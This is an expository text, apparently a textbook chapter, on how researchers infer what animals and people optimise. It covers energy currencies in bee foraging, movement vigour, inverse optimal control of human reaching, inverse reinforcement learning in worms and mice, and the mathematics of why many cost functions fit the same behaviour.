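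The two currencies predict different behaviour here because flying uses little energy compared with what the nectar provides. On Schmid-Hempel and colleagues' figures, with 20 seconds of flight between flowers, an empty bee uses about 0.7 joules to visit one more flower, and a bee carrying nectar from 19 flowers uses about 0.9. By then her net gain from another flower has fallen by only 2 per cent, so she should carry on to about 55 flowers to maximise her net rate. But her gain per joule used has fallen by a fifth, to the average for the whole trip, so she should leave after 19 to maximise efficiency. The rule for efficiency is the marginal value theorem with energy used in place of time.

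The researchers calculated both predictions for each bee from her own flight and handling times. The actual loads differed clearly from the net-rate predictions (t = 8.54) but not from the efficiency predictions (t = 0.43). The model's metabolic rates came from other studies, but efficiency still fitted better when the researchers doubled or halved them. The fit was far from perfect, because where efficiency predicted ten more flowers, the bees visited only six or seven more.

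### Why a bee might save energy

Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggested that a worker bee can do only a limited amount of flying in her life. Work published in 1982 had indicated that the flight metabolism of honeybees breaks down with use, after which they can no longer forage. If so, each joule a bee spends on flying uses up some of her capacity to fly, and collecting more nectar doesn't restore it.

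In a hypothetical colony, each worker can use 1,000 joules before she wears out and has to be replaced. With option A she uses 0.5 joules a second, lasts 2,000 seconds and brings home a net 4,000 joules. With option B she uses 0.2 joules a second, lasts 5,000 seconds and brings home a net 9,000. If raising a new worker takes 3,000 joules, a colony that keeps a fixed number of foragers at work gains (4,000 − 3,000)/2,000 = 0.5 joules a second per forager under A, and (9,000 − 3,000)/5,000 = 1.2 under B. The colony therefore does better in the long run if its workers choose B, even though B gives a lower net rate on each trip (1.8 joules a second, compared with 2 under A). If raising a replacement takes less than about 670 joules, A is better for the colony.

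So maximising efficiency need not conflict with maximising rate at the level of the colony, and neither currency is right for every colony. Charlton and Houston (2010), in *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?*, caution that efficient workers bring home the most energy over their lives, but their colony does not necessarily produce new workers fastest.

Its proposers acknowledged that this explanation came after the result, and they wanted to see the model work elsewhere. *Central-place foraging in honey bees* (Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel, 1986) used data that Josué Núñez had collected with feeders 100 to 2,000 metres from the hive. Núñez's bees filled their crops more when the nectar flowed faster and when the journey was longer. Both currencies predict that trend, but each matched the actual loads only with a particular value for how steeply energy use rises with load. Efficiency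 fitted with physiologically plausible values, while net rate fitted only if carrying nectar used more energy than the known physiology allowed.

Kacelnik and colleagues re-estimated that value from the new data, so this was a weaker test than applying the 1985 model unchanged. The efficiency model also predicted full crops at every distance when the flow was high, but at 600 metres or less the bees stopped before their crops were full. Núñez instead suggested that a bee misses news from other workers about better flowers if it stays away too long.

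A more serious objection is that a heavier load may not make a bee use much more energy. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees carrying the same weight of nectar used more energy when the source was richer. At poor sources, their energy use did not rise during the visit, even as the crop filled. If energy use depends on a bee's motivation rather than her load, leaving early saves her much less energy than the 1985 model assumed, and the efficiency explanation for part-filled crops is much weaker.

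### Bumblebees and a test that separates the currencies

The textbook answer used to be that bumblebees maximise their net rate of energy gain. Charlton and Houston re-examined four studies that a standard 1986 text had cited as evidence for this, and calculated what the bees would have done if they were maximising efficiency instead.

The original researchers in the four bee studies had not set out to compare net rate with efficiency, and their measurements were too coarse to do it. In one study, bees worked their way up foxglove stems, on which the higher flowers hold less nectar. They should have left after the fourth flower if they maximised net rate and after the fifth if they maximised efficiency, and they left after 4.55 on average. In another, a bee was supposed to abandon a larkspur plant if its first flower held less than a critical amount of nectar, 0.25 microlitres under net rate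 and 0.19 under efficiency. The experimenter had offered flowers with 0, 0.5 or 1.5 microlitres, none of which falls between the two thresholds. A third study compared six rules for moving between the flowers of a monkshood, and four of them scored exactly the same as the real bees on both currencies. The fourth study, of bees dividing their time between two patches, did not separate the currencies either.

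Charlton and Houston suggested changing the energy in the food. Halving the gain to 5 joules for both options in the table changes the net rate to 3/4 = 0.75 for A and 4/5 = 0.8 for B, so an animal that maximises net rate should switch from A to B. Efficiency halves for both options, so B remains the more efficient. An experimenter can look for the switch without knowing the bee's metabolic rate precisely.

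Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, found another way to make the currencies predict different choices. They built artificial flowers with slippery surfaces, 15 horizontal and 15 vertical. Bees could stand on the horizontal ones but nearly always had to hover at the vertical ones. Hovering increased the median time per visit by about half, from 14.3 to 21.2 seconds, and the energy used thirteenfold, from 0.13 to 1.72 joules. A vertical flower was therefore much less attractive to a bee trying to save energy, but only slightly less attractive to one trying to save time.

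Thirty-six bees each foraged under one of three conditions. When all the flowers held 35 per cent sugar, the bees almost completely abandoned the vertical ones. When the vertical flowers held 50 per cent and the horizontal ones 35, most bees began on the vertical flowers and moved to the horizontal ones, which improved both their net rate and their efficiency. In the informative condition, the vertical flowers held 50 per cent and the horizontal ones 20. Switching would have made the bees more efficient, but ten of the twelve stayed with the vertical flowers.

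Pattrick and colleagues conclude that bumblebees maximise net rate. Their result is strong evidence against efficiency in this setting, but supports net rate less directly. In the informative condition, the estimated net rates of the two kinds of flower did not differ significantly, so a bee that maximised net rate had no reason to prefer either. The bees may have stayed with the vertical flowers just because they had learned to use them earlier, when the flowers were easy to grip. Pattrick and colleagues also note that only 12 bees faced this choice, and that a colony with plenty of stored nectar might favour a different currency.

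Bumblebees and honeybees may really differ in what they maximise. A bumblebee colony has a limited season in which to grow and reproduce, so getting energy quickly is highly valuable. But even honeybees don't always behave as if they are saving energy. Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016), in *Honeybee economics*, measured the carbon dioxide that 22 bees gave off while drinking sugar solution, and filmed them with a heat-sensitive camera. A bee warms herself by working her flight muscles, and a warm bee drinks faster. When the solution flowed freely, bees in the shade kept producing about 60 milliwatts of heat even as the air warmed to 29 °C, which let them drink faster. When the flow was only 15 microlitres a minute, they produced less heat as the air warmed.

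Stabentheiner and Kovac interpret this as a switch from maximising intake rate to maximising efficiency, but a bee that maximised only net rate could behave the same way. When the feeder limits the flow, extra warmth doesn't get her any more sugar per minute, so every joule she saves increases her net rate as well as her efficiency. The switch is therefore consistent with either goal. Stabentheiner and Kovac also looked for the advantage of a part-filled crop and did not find it. Efficiency at the feeder stayed level or rose as the bees drank more. However, they measured the bees only at the feeder and left out the loaded flights on which the 1985 explanation relied.

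### Speed as a foraging decision

So far we have treated the travel time T as fixed by the habitat. But an animal can shorten it by using more energy to move faster. Reza Shadmehr, Alaa Ahmed and their colleagues have argued that animals set the speed of their movements by the same rule they use to decide when to leave a patch. This would justify the time penalty that Wong and colleagues added to their energy model of reaching.

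Hage, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Effort cost of harvest affects decisions and movement vigor of marmosets*, assume that a movement over distance d lasting T seconds costs

e(T) = d²/T + kT,

where the first term penalises haste and the second is a running cost. The cheapest movement lasts d/√k seconds. An animal that maximises its overall rate J, meaning rewards minus efforts divided by total time, should instead move faster until saving another second would cost more energy than a second is worth. A second is worth J, so the best duration satisfies −e′(T) = J, which gives

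T = d/√(k + J).

If k is 1 and the animal gains 3 units a second, the best movement takes half as long as the one that uses the least energy. An animal should move faster the richer its surroundings are. Researchers call this speed vigour and measure it relative to the usual speed for a movement of the same size.

Yoon, Geary and colleagues (2018), in *Control of movement vigor and decision making during foraging*, applied the idea to human eye movements. In this account, a person harvests information by looking at something, and a saccade moves the gaze to the next place. How long the gaze stays and how fast the eye then moves are therefore parts of one foraging problem.

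Hage and colleagues tested the combination on two marmosets, small monkeys that earned dabs of food by following targets with their eyes. The food collected in a tube, and a marmoset could stop working at any time to lick it out. A marmoset typically attempted about eight rounds of targets, succeeded in four or five and then licked about 18 times. On some days the researchers moved the tube farther from the mouth, which made licking harder. The theory predicts that the animal will then let more food build up before each harvest and will move more slowly because its overall rate has dropped. Both marmosets worked longer and moved more slowly. Even their eye movements slowed, although moving the tube had not made those any harder.

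That pairing is the strongest part of the evidence, because an animal that had merely lost interest would slow down but would be unlikely to work longer between meals. The exact formula has less support. Nobody has measured how much energy a lick uses, so Hage and colleagues borrowed the shape of the curve from reaching and walking. They also had to make the cost of work grow with the square of the number of rounds. The marmosets' faster saccades were also more accurate, which does not fit easily with the theories of reaching, since signal-dependent noise alone should have made them less accurate.

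Vigour reflects more than the rate of reward. Lyu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial variation of saccade vigor with dual decision processes*, had macaques search for a target whose colour made it stand out and whose shape told them whether to look at it, and varied how easy the colour and shape were to make out. In the 2025 version of the paper, they report that the ease of each judgement can affect the speed of the saccade that follows. A fast saccade may therefore mean that the animal expects a good reward, or only that it saw clearly where to look.

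## How is a cost function computed from recorded behaviour?

In most of the reaching studies described so far, researchers guessed a cost, computed the movement that minimises it and compared that movement with recordings. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) point out in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* that a researcher who compares a few costs and picks the best cannot tell whether some other cost would do as well or better. Inverse optimal control widens the search by letting a computer try any weighted mixture of candidate costs, though the researcher still has to supply the candidates.

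### A search within a search

The researcher lists candidate costs φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ, such as jerk, torque change and mechanical work, and assumes that the person minimises a weighted sum

J = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

in which no weight is negative. The computer then goes through four steps:

1. Pick a set of weights.
2. Find the movement with the lowest J under those weights, given the mechanics of the arm.
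3. Measure the distance between that movement and the recording.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the distance, and go back to step 2.

It stops when no small adjustment helps. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because step 2 is a complete optimisation inside a larger one.

Suppose that a movement consists of a single number, the height h at which a person touches a wall, in centimetres above the shoulder. The smoothest reach ends at 10 and the one that takes the least energy ends at −20, and each cost grows with the square of the distance from its own best point. The mixture is

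J = (h − 10)² + w(h + 20)²,

which is lowest at h = (10 − 20w)/(1 + w). Say the person touches the wall at −5. The computer might try w = 0, which predicts 10 and misses by 15. With w = 0.5 the prediction is 0 and with w = 2 it is −10, so both miss by 5. With w = 1 the prediction is −5, which is right.

If the person touches the wall at 30, no weight fits. The computer will still return an answer, w = 0, and we can tell that the list lacks the right cost only from the remaining error of 20 centimetres. In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) test the list using the distance between the recording and the nearest movement that is best under some weighting. If the distance is large, they advise redesigning the list. The exact distance is usually impractical to compute, so they calculate upper and lower bounds on it.

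Real reaches are much harder to fit than this example. Step 2 can take minutes, and the search may need hundreds of rounds. The search can also stop at weights that fit better than any similar weights but are not the best overall, so researchers restart it from different weights. Doubling every weight leaves the best movement unchanged, so they fix one weight at 1 and read the others relative to it. There is also no agreed measure of distance for step 3, and the weights that best reproduce the fingertip's path may not best reproduce the joint angles.

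### Checking only the optimality conditions

A faster method skips step 2. A tiny change to the best movement should leave its cost almost unchanged, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley. In the wall example, raising the hand slightly from −5 lowers the smoothness cost at a rate of 30 per centimetre and raises the energy cost at the same rate. These changes cancel out only if w is 1, so the computer can find the weight without finding a best movement for any weight. A whole movement has to satisfy many such conditions, and the computer looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying them all. Mathematicians call these the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and the method is called inverse KKT.

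The method works well on perfect data, but slight noise can change its answer completely. Suppose that an elbow turns 60 degrees in one second in the way that minimises squared acceleration plus w times squared velocity, added up over the movement. If x is the angle and each prime stands for a rate of change, the optimality condition is

x″″ = w x″,

so the computer can estimate w by comparing the fourth derivative of the recording with the second. If the true w is 25, the fourth derivative never exceeds about 12,000 (in degrees and seconds). Now suppose that the camera adds a ripple of 0.1 degrees, ten times a second. Every differentiation multiplies the ripple by 2π × 10, or about 63, so its fourth derivative reaches 1.6 million and swamps the elbow's own. Fitting w by least squares then gives about −2,500 instead of 25.

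The same ripple hardly affects the two-level method, which compares positions. Movements that minimise this cost don't tremble ten times a second, so the one closest to the recording is almost the same with or without the ripple.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, report that others have found large errors in the weights from inverse KKT with noise of just 0.1 degrees. Mathematicians have proved that collecting more noisy recordings does not guarantee that the estimates approach the right weights. Many researchers used the method anyway, and few computed the movement that their weights predicted, a check that would have exposed bad weights.

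Bečanović and colleagues propose a compromise in which the computer adjusts the weights and a movement together, keeping the movement as close as possible to the recording while making it satisfy the conditions exactly. On a simulated reach with five candidate costs, this took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 for the two-level method, and it recovered the movement well even from very noisy data. At some noise levels, however, it recovered the right movement but the wrong weights. They attribute this to candidate costs that produce similar movements, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, and expect that fitting several reaches at once would help.

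### Reaching for a bar

Berret and colleagues applied the two-level method to 20 people. Each sat in front of a vertical bar 2.5 metres long, looked at it, closed their eyes and touched it with a fingertip in one quick movement. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, 2,000 in all. Nobody told them how high to touch the bar, so rival costs could predict different heights. All but two people touched roughly the same part of the bar each time they started from a given posture.

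The list had eight candidates:

- hand jerk, joint jerk and joint acceleration, which all penalise a lack of smoothness;
- joint torque and torque change;
- the mechanical work done by the joint torques;
- the activity of the neurons that drive the muscles;
- a "geodesic" cost, which favours short paths, with distance defined by kinetic energy.

For each person, the computer searched for a single set of weights that would fit the average reach from all five postures. This required solving for a best movement about 10,000 times across the 20 people.

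The weights are hard to compare because the costs have different units. Expressing work in millijoules instead of joules would make its weight a thousand times smaller without changing any prediction. Berret and colleagues therefore calculated each cost's share of the total, wᵢφᵢ/J. On average, mechanical work made up about 40 per cent and joint smoothness (acceleration and jerk together) about 35 per cent. Torque change and neural activity contributed almost nothing. This mixture clearly fitted 15 of the 20 people.

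A term can make up most of the total cost and still have little influence on which movement is best. Suppose one reach scores 100 for work and 10 for roughness, and another scores 101 for work and 5 for roughness. The second has the lower total cost, 106 compared with 110, entirely because it is smoother, although work makes up 95 per cent of its cost.

The shape of the paths is better evidence that both joint acceleration and mechanical work matter. From two of the starting postures, people's fingertips rose above the straight line to the bar. Joint acceleration alone predicted that they would sag below it, and mechanical work alone predicted too high an arch, while a mixture of the two predicted about the right path. Berret and colleagues then tested a single mixture for all 20 people. It matched the paths better overall than any one cost, although joint acceleration alone better predicted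 where people would touch the bar, with an average error of about 5 centimetres compared with 8. The comparison favours the mixture somewhat, because the researchers had used the same reaches to choose its component costs and their ratio.

The computer also produced weights for the two people who touched the bar erratically. Their cost functions included no mechanical work, and the predicted paths differed from the recorded ones by just over 6 centimetres, more than for almost anyone else. The procedure returns a cost function for any recording, so getting one is not evidence that the person was minimising anything.

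The result depends on the costs missing from the list as well as those on it. Berret and colleagues left out minimum variance because their model of the arm contained no noise. Their list also lacked the metabolic cost of changing force, which Wong and colleagues measured ten years later. If people were minimising either of these, the fitted cost function could only have approximated the effect using the eight costs on the list.

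### The same reaches with changing weights

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed reaches from 15 of these people and came to a different conclusion. They let the weights change in the course of a reach, since a person might care about speed at first and accuracy near the end. They also used a form of IRL that treats a movement as more probable the lower its cost:

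P = e^(−J of the recording) / Σ e^(−J),

where the sum covers the recording and a set of alternative movements. The computer adjusts the weights to raise P and solves for the best movement under the new weights. If this is closer to the recording than before, it joins the alternatives and the process repeats.

Fitting the weights separately to each person and posture gave an average joint-angle error of 9.59 degrees, compared with 15.44 degrees for Berret and colleagues' fixed weights. Joint acceleration now dominated the cost, especially at the start and end of the reach. Torque change contributed in the middle, and mechanical work contributed little.

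Mehrdad and colleagues also fitted one set of changing weights to everybody, and their main result is that this reduced the error by 27 per cent. That figure is unreliable because it rests on an overall error of 11.17 degrees, which the paper gives both for the weights fitted to each person and for the shared weights, and which matches neither set of results for the five postures. Both sets average about 12.5 degrees, an improvement of about 20 per cent. The shared weights still did as well as the personal ones, which is some support for the idea that people have a cost function in common.

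Much of the improvement may come from the extra parameters. Berret and colleagues had used eight weights for all of a person's reaches. Mehrdad and colleagues divided each reach into windows, up to one for every two samples, and used seven weights in each window. A 0.7-second reach sampled 100 times a second could have 35 windows and 245 weights. The recording would contain 280 numbers, the angles and velocities of two joints at 70 moments.

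In a smaller study, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had compared different numbers of windows. They fitted the weights to half of one person's reaches, then tested them on the other half and on a second person. The errors, in degrees, were:

| Windows | Reaches used for fitting | Same person's other reaches | Second person's reaches |
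|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Six windows did better than one even for the second person, so weights that change from window to window capture something real about how people reach. Eight windows did better than six only for the first person's reaches.

Mehrdad and colleagues dropped hand jerk, joint jerk and neural activity from the list and added hand and joint velocities, which may also explain why joint acceleration ranked first. When a single joint makes a minimum-jerk movement, its acceleration is proportional to s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), where s is the fraction of the movement time that has passed. Minimising squared acceleration with a constant weight gives a different movement, which starts and stops abruptly. But if the weight is proportional to 1/[s(1 − s)], which is high at both ends and low in the middle, the best movement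 is exactly the minimum-jerk one. People who minimised jerk could therefore appear to be minimising acceleration with a weight that is higher at the start and end, the pattern that Mehrdad and colleagues found.

Mehrdad and colleagues give several reasons for disagreeing with Berret and colleagues about energy. One is that fixing a weight at 1 restricted the earlier search. That seems unlikely to matter much, because fixing a weight only sets the scale unless that weight should have been zero, and the fixed weight was for joint acceleration, which has a large part in both teams' answers. A better reason is that with errors of 15 degrees, many different mixtures might fit equally badly. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of shared weights that miss by 12.5 degrees. The two teams also fitted different data. Berret and colleagues matched the path of the fingertip, while Mehrdad and colleagues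 matched joint angles and velocities and then compared the two sets of weights on joint angles. It remains open whether people also save mechanical energy in this task.

### Inferring beliefs along with rewards

The reaching studies assumed that people know how their own arms work, but an animal may be wrong about its surroundings. If an animal has to walk to where a light flashed a moment ago and always stops short, it may dislike long walks, or it may think it has walked farther than it has.

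*Inverse rational control* estimates an animal's rewards and beliefs together. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) introduced the method for foraging. It assumes that animals act optimally given their assumptions about the world, which may be false. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) called such behaviour rational but not optimal, and extended the method to continuous movement.

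Researchers begin with a family of possible agents. A list of parameters, θ, specifies what each agent finds rewarding, how it thinks the world works and how noisy its senses are. The researchers then train one neural network to act as well as possible for any θ, so they do not have to solve for the best behaviour again each time θ changes. They can see what the recorded agent did but not what it sensed, so they sample 50 sequences of sensations it might have had, compute what it would have believed in each case, and adjust θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

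Kwon and colleagues tested this on a virtual-reality task that neuroscientists already used with animals. A "firefly" blinks on the ground and disappears, and the agent earns a reward if it stops close enough to where the firefly was. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to judge its progress from the ground's texture streaming past. After 500 fireflies, the estimates closely matched the true rewards and beliefs. However, these agents were simulated under the same assumptions as the method. In an earlier paper with the same title, *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) caution that the best-fitting agent is rational by construction. A real animal might not belong to the family of agents being fitted.

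### Worms on a temperature gradient

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans*. On a surface that is warmer at one end, a worm that grew up with food at 20 °C heads for that temperature, while a worm that starved at 20 °C avoids it. The researchers put 80 to 150 worms at a time on surfaces that ranged from 14 to 20, 17 to 23 or 20 to 26 °C and tracked each worm for an hour.

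They described a worm's state by two numbers, the temperature T and how fast it was changing, dT. They left out the worm's position, because a worm has no map of the surface. They also had to specify what a worm would do if it made no effort to steer, and assumed that it would carry on in roughly the same direction. Steering away from this default has a cost, and the best policy then has a simple form:

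π(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) e^(v(s′)),

where p is the probability of moving from state s to s′ without steering, π is the probability with steering, and v is the value of a state, meaning the total of rewards minus steering costs that the worm can expect from there. If a worm would drift into states A and B equally often but in fact enters A three times as often, v must be higher at A by ln 3, or about 1.1. The reward follows from the values:

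r(s) = v(s) − ln Σ p(s′|s) e^(v(s′)).

Unlike the two-level search, this calculation cannot get stuck at a second-best answer. It needed one more assumption, that similar states have similar values, which cut the error by 88 per cent in tests on simulated worms.

For fed worms, value was highest at a steady 20 °C. In colder places they favoured rising temperatures, and in warmer places falling ones. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature, whatever that temperature was. For starved worms, value dipped at 20 °C, and they avoided that temperature using only the current temperature, not its rate of change. The more informative finding is that fed worms also use the rate of change, because where the worms gathered could be seen without inferring a reward. A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted fed worms' movements in held-out data better than a model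 with temperature alone. Worms that lacked a pair of heat-sensing neurons (AFD) headed for the cold and no longer responded to the rate of change, which fits earlier evidence that these neurons signal it.

A state can have a high value without having a high reward. A cold worm gains from warming up because that leads to 20 °C, so a high value for rising temperatures reflects the worm's route and doesn't necessarily mean that it likes warming for its own sake.

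### Mice whose goals change

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), let the reward change over time in a study of mice exploring a labyrinth. They wrote the reward at place s and time t as

r(s,t) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …,

where each u is a "goal map" that gives every place in the maze a fixed reward, and each α is a weight that rises and falls smoothly. One map might give a high reward to the water spout, and its weight would fall as the mouse drank. The method returned interpretable maps for two groups of mice. As in the reanalysis of reaching, changing weights let the model fit more behaviour, but here the maps stay the same throughout, which limits how much the weights can explain away.

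*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models goals as changing in jumps rather than gradually. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke and colleagues (2025) also assume that animals switch between goals, such as finding water, resting and exploring, but they add memory to the model. A mouse at a junction may turn left because it has just come from the right. A model without memory has to explain the turn by the reward on the left, so it can wrongly infer that the mouse prefers to go there. On recordings of real animals, their model, SWIRL, performed better than models without memory.

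A mouse's true reward is unknown, but *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a partial check by comparing inferred rewards with dopamine, a chemical that carries signals related to reward. The researchers measured dopamine in mice that wandered around an arena with no reward on offer, while a depth camera recorded their movements. They split the movements into short units, such as sniffing and grooming, and inferred rewards from the order in which the units occurred. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine level. This accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation, and dopamine is itself an imperfect measure of reward.

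*MA-UITD* (2026) fits reward functions to two animals at once, using recordings of pairs of mice that got a reward only if both went to the same zone. With training, one mouse in each pair came to lead and the other to follow. In principle a mouse's reward function could depend on anything in the task, so the researchers restricted it in advance to the positions of the two mice and the distance between them. Under that restriction, the inferred reward rose steeply for followers when the mice were close together, and much less for leaders. Followers may have valued company, but they would also have had good reason to stay close if they cared only about the task's reward, which they could get only by ending up where their partners did.

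## How many cost functions fit the same behaviour?

The followers would make the same movements whether they valued company or cared only about the task's reward, so recording the same mice for longer or with better cameras would not settle which goal they had. Researchers call a cost function unidentifiable if an observer could not single it out even with perfect and unlimited recordings.

One cost function fits anything. If x* is the recorded behaviour, let the cost of behaviour x be

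J(x) = |x − x*|²,

the squared distance between x and what the agent actually did. A man who trips over a kerb has minimised this cost, because nothing could be closer to his own stumble. Every behaviour is therefore optimal for some cost function. An optimality model has content only because the researcher rules out most cost functions in advance.

### Linear rules and quadratic costs

In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed this as a mathematical problem in *When Is a Linear System Optimal?* He asked for all the cost functions that a given feedback law minimises. He considered only linear systems with a single command, linear feedback laws and quadratic costs, all constant over time.

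Suppose a person uses a joystick to hold a cursor on a mark. If x is the cursor's distance from the mark and u is the velocity that the joystick adds, then

dx/dt = ax + u.

When a is 0, the cursor stays wherever the person leaves it. When a is positive, it runs away from the mark, and runs faster the farther it gets. The observer finds that the person always follows the rule u = −kx with k = 2, pushing a cursor that is 3 centimetres off the mark back at 6 centimetres a second. The observer assumes that the person minimises

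J = ∫₀^∞ (qx² + ru²) dt,

where q is the weight on error and r the weight on effort, meaning the squared command.

To find the weights, write the lowest possible future cost from position x as px². At each moment the cost the person incurs must equal the drop in future cost, and no other command can do better:

0 = min over u of [qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + u)].

The best command is u = −(p/r)x, so p must equal rk. Putting that back into the equation gives

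q/r = k² − 2ak.

For k = 2, the ratio is 4 if the observer assumes that a is 0, 2 if a is 0.5, and 0 if a is 1. From the same pushes on the joystick, the observer would infer a strong concern for error, a weaker one, or none. If the cursor stays put when left alone, only a dislike of error could make anyone spend effort on correcting it. If it runs away, an early correction saves a larger one later, and when a is 1, the rule u = −2x is the least effortful way to get the cursor back to the mark. The correct inference depends on what the person believes a to be, so an observer who knows the equipment perfectly can still get the wrong ratio.

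If a is 1.5, the ratio is −2, and the person would have to like error. Yet the rule still brings the cursor back. Kalman found the general test: a stable control law is optimal for a cost of this kind only if its "return difference", a measure of how much feedback reduces the effect of disturbances, is at least 1 at every frequency. For the cursor, the square of the return difference at frequency ω is

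1 + (k² − 2ak)/(ω² + a²),

which is at least 1 exactly when q/r is not negative. With the costs restricted in this way, behaviour can contradict the assumption that a person is optimising.

That possibility disappears if the cost may include a cross term, 2sxu, which multiplies the error by the command. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear control law without internal dynamics, meaning one that depends only on the present state, is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For the cursor it is easy to find one:

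(u + 2x)² = 4x² + 4xu + u².

This cost is zero when u = −2x and positive otherwise, whatever the value of a. Like the kerb cost, it penalises departures from the recorded behaviour, although the expanded form on the right looks like an ordinary mixture of error and effort. Kreindler and Jameson also showed that if the cost may depend on how fast the command changes, nearly any linear controller with a memory is optimal too. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, went beyond quadratic costs and derived the conditions under which two costs that add up over time lead to the same control law.

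### Rewards that cancel out

When a is 0, the cross term doesn't affect behaviour. The cursor's velocity is then u, so 2sxu is s times the rate at which x² changes. Over the whole movement, it adds up to s times the change in x². If the cursor starts at x₀ and ends on the mark, the total is −sx₀². With s at 5 and a start 3 centimetres away, the term lowers the person's total cost by 45, however she moves the cursor to the mark. Someone who enjoys every push towards the mark will therefore move the joystick in exactly the same way as someone who is indifferent to pushing.

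Computer scientists use the same cancellation to help machines learn. A program that gets a reward only at the end of a maze may wander for a long time before finding it, so engineers add small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The danger is that the program will collect the small rewards and ignore the exit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add

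βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where β is the discount factor. Over a whole run every potential except the first cancels, and the additions come to −Φ(s₀), which the agent can no longer change.

Suppose the potential is 10 at a bee's flower patch and 0 at its hive, and β is 0.9. Flying out adds 9 to the bee's reward, each step spent at the patch subtracts 1, and flying home subtracts 10. If the bee flies out and straight back, the discounted changes sum to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it stays for one step, they sum to 9 − 0.9 − 8.1, which is also 0. A bee that loves arriving at flowers and hates leaving them could therefore behave exactly like one that cares only about nectar.

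Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a difference in potential is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. If an observer has watched an agent in only one environment, many more rewards fit its behaviour.

### All the rewards that fit one policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out the complete set. Let R be a list of the rewards for being in each state, P_π the table of probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a the same table if the agent always took action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

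(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − βP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the agent's policy. The inequality means that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the agent's chosen action as under any other action.

Suppose a mouse can move freely between a den, a stream and a tree, and always goes to the tree and stays there. The inequalities reduce to two: the tree's reward must be at least as high as the den's and at least as high as the stream's. Rewards for the den, stream and tree of (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0.9, 0, 1) all fit. The mouse has never had to choose between the den and the stream, so its behaviour gives no evidence about which it prefers. Rewards of (0, 0, 0) also fit, because when no place has any reward, going to the tree is as good as any other choice.

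Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that gives the observed policy the greatest advantage over other policies. With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, this method gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, which would make the mouse indifferent between the den and the stream. The convention is reasonable, but the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence of that indifference.

Amin and Singh (2016) argue in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of the ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour is harmless. Rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 are just rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 shifted and rescaled, and both sets lead to the same choices in every environment. Amin and Singh therefore treat them as equivalent. They also do not require an algorithm to recognise an agent with no preferences, since such an agent might do anything.

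The argument that adding a constant to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged assumes that the agent lives for ever. If the agent can decide when a task ends, a constant reward or penalty per second, such as the time penalty in Wong and colleagues' model of reaching, affects its behaviour.

An agent's mistakes can narrow the set of possible rewards. If a mouse always takes the better of two paths, the observer learns which is better but not by how much. If it takes the better path 73 per cent of the time, and the odds of a choice grow exponentially with its value, the difference in value is 1 unit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that choices with this pattern of error determine the reward more closely than perfect choices do. The paper finds the same when people rank pairs of behaviours,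 because error-free rankings reveal only an order. But the extra information comes from the assumed pattern of error, so if the real errors follow a different pattern, the observer's estimates of the differences in value will be wrong.

Even with the right pattern, a great deal remains open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that the observer can assign any value v(s) at all to each state and still find a reward that fits:

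r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a)v(s′),

where π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, and λ sets how random its choices are. In a maze with 100 places and 4 moves from each, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The observed frequencies supply only 300 independent ones, because the four at each place must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each place.

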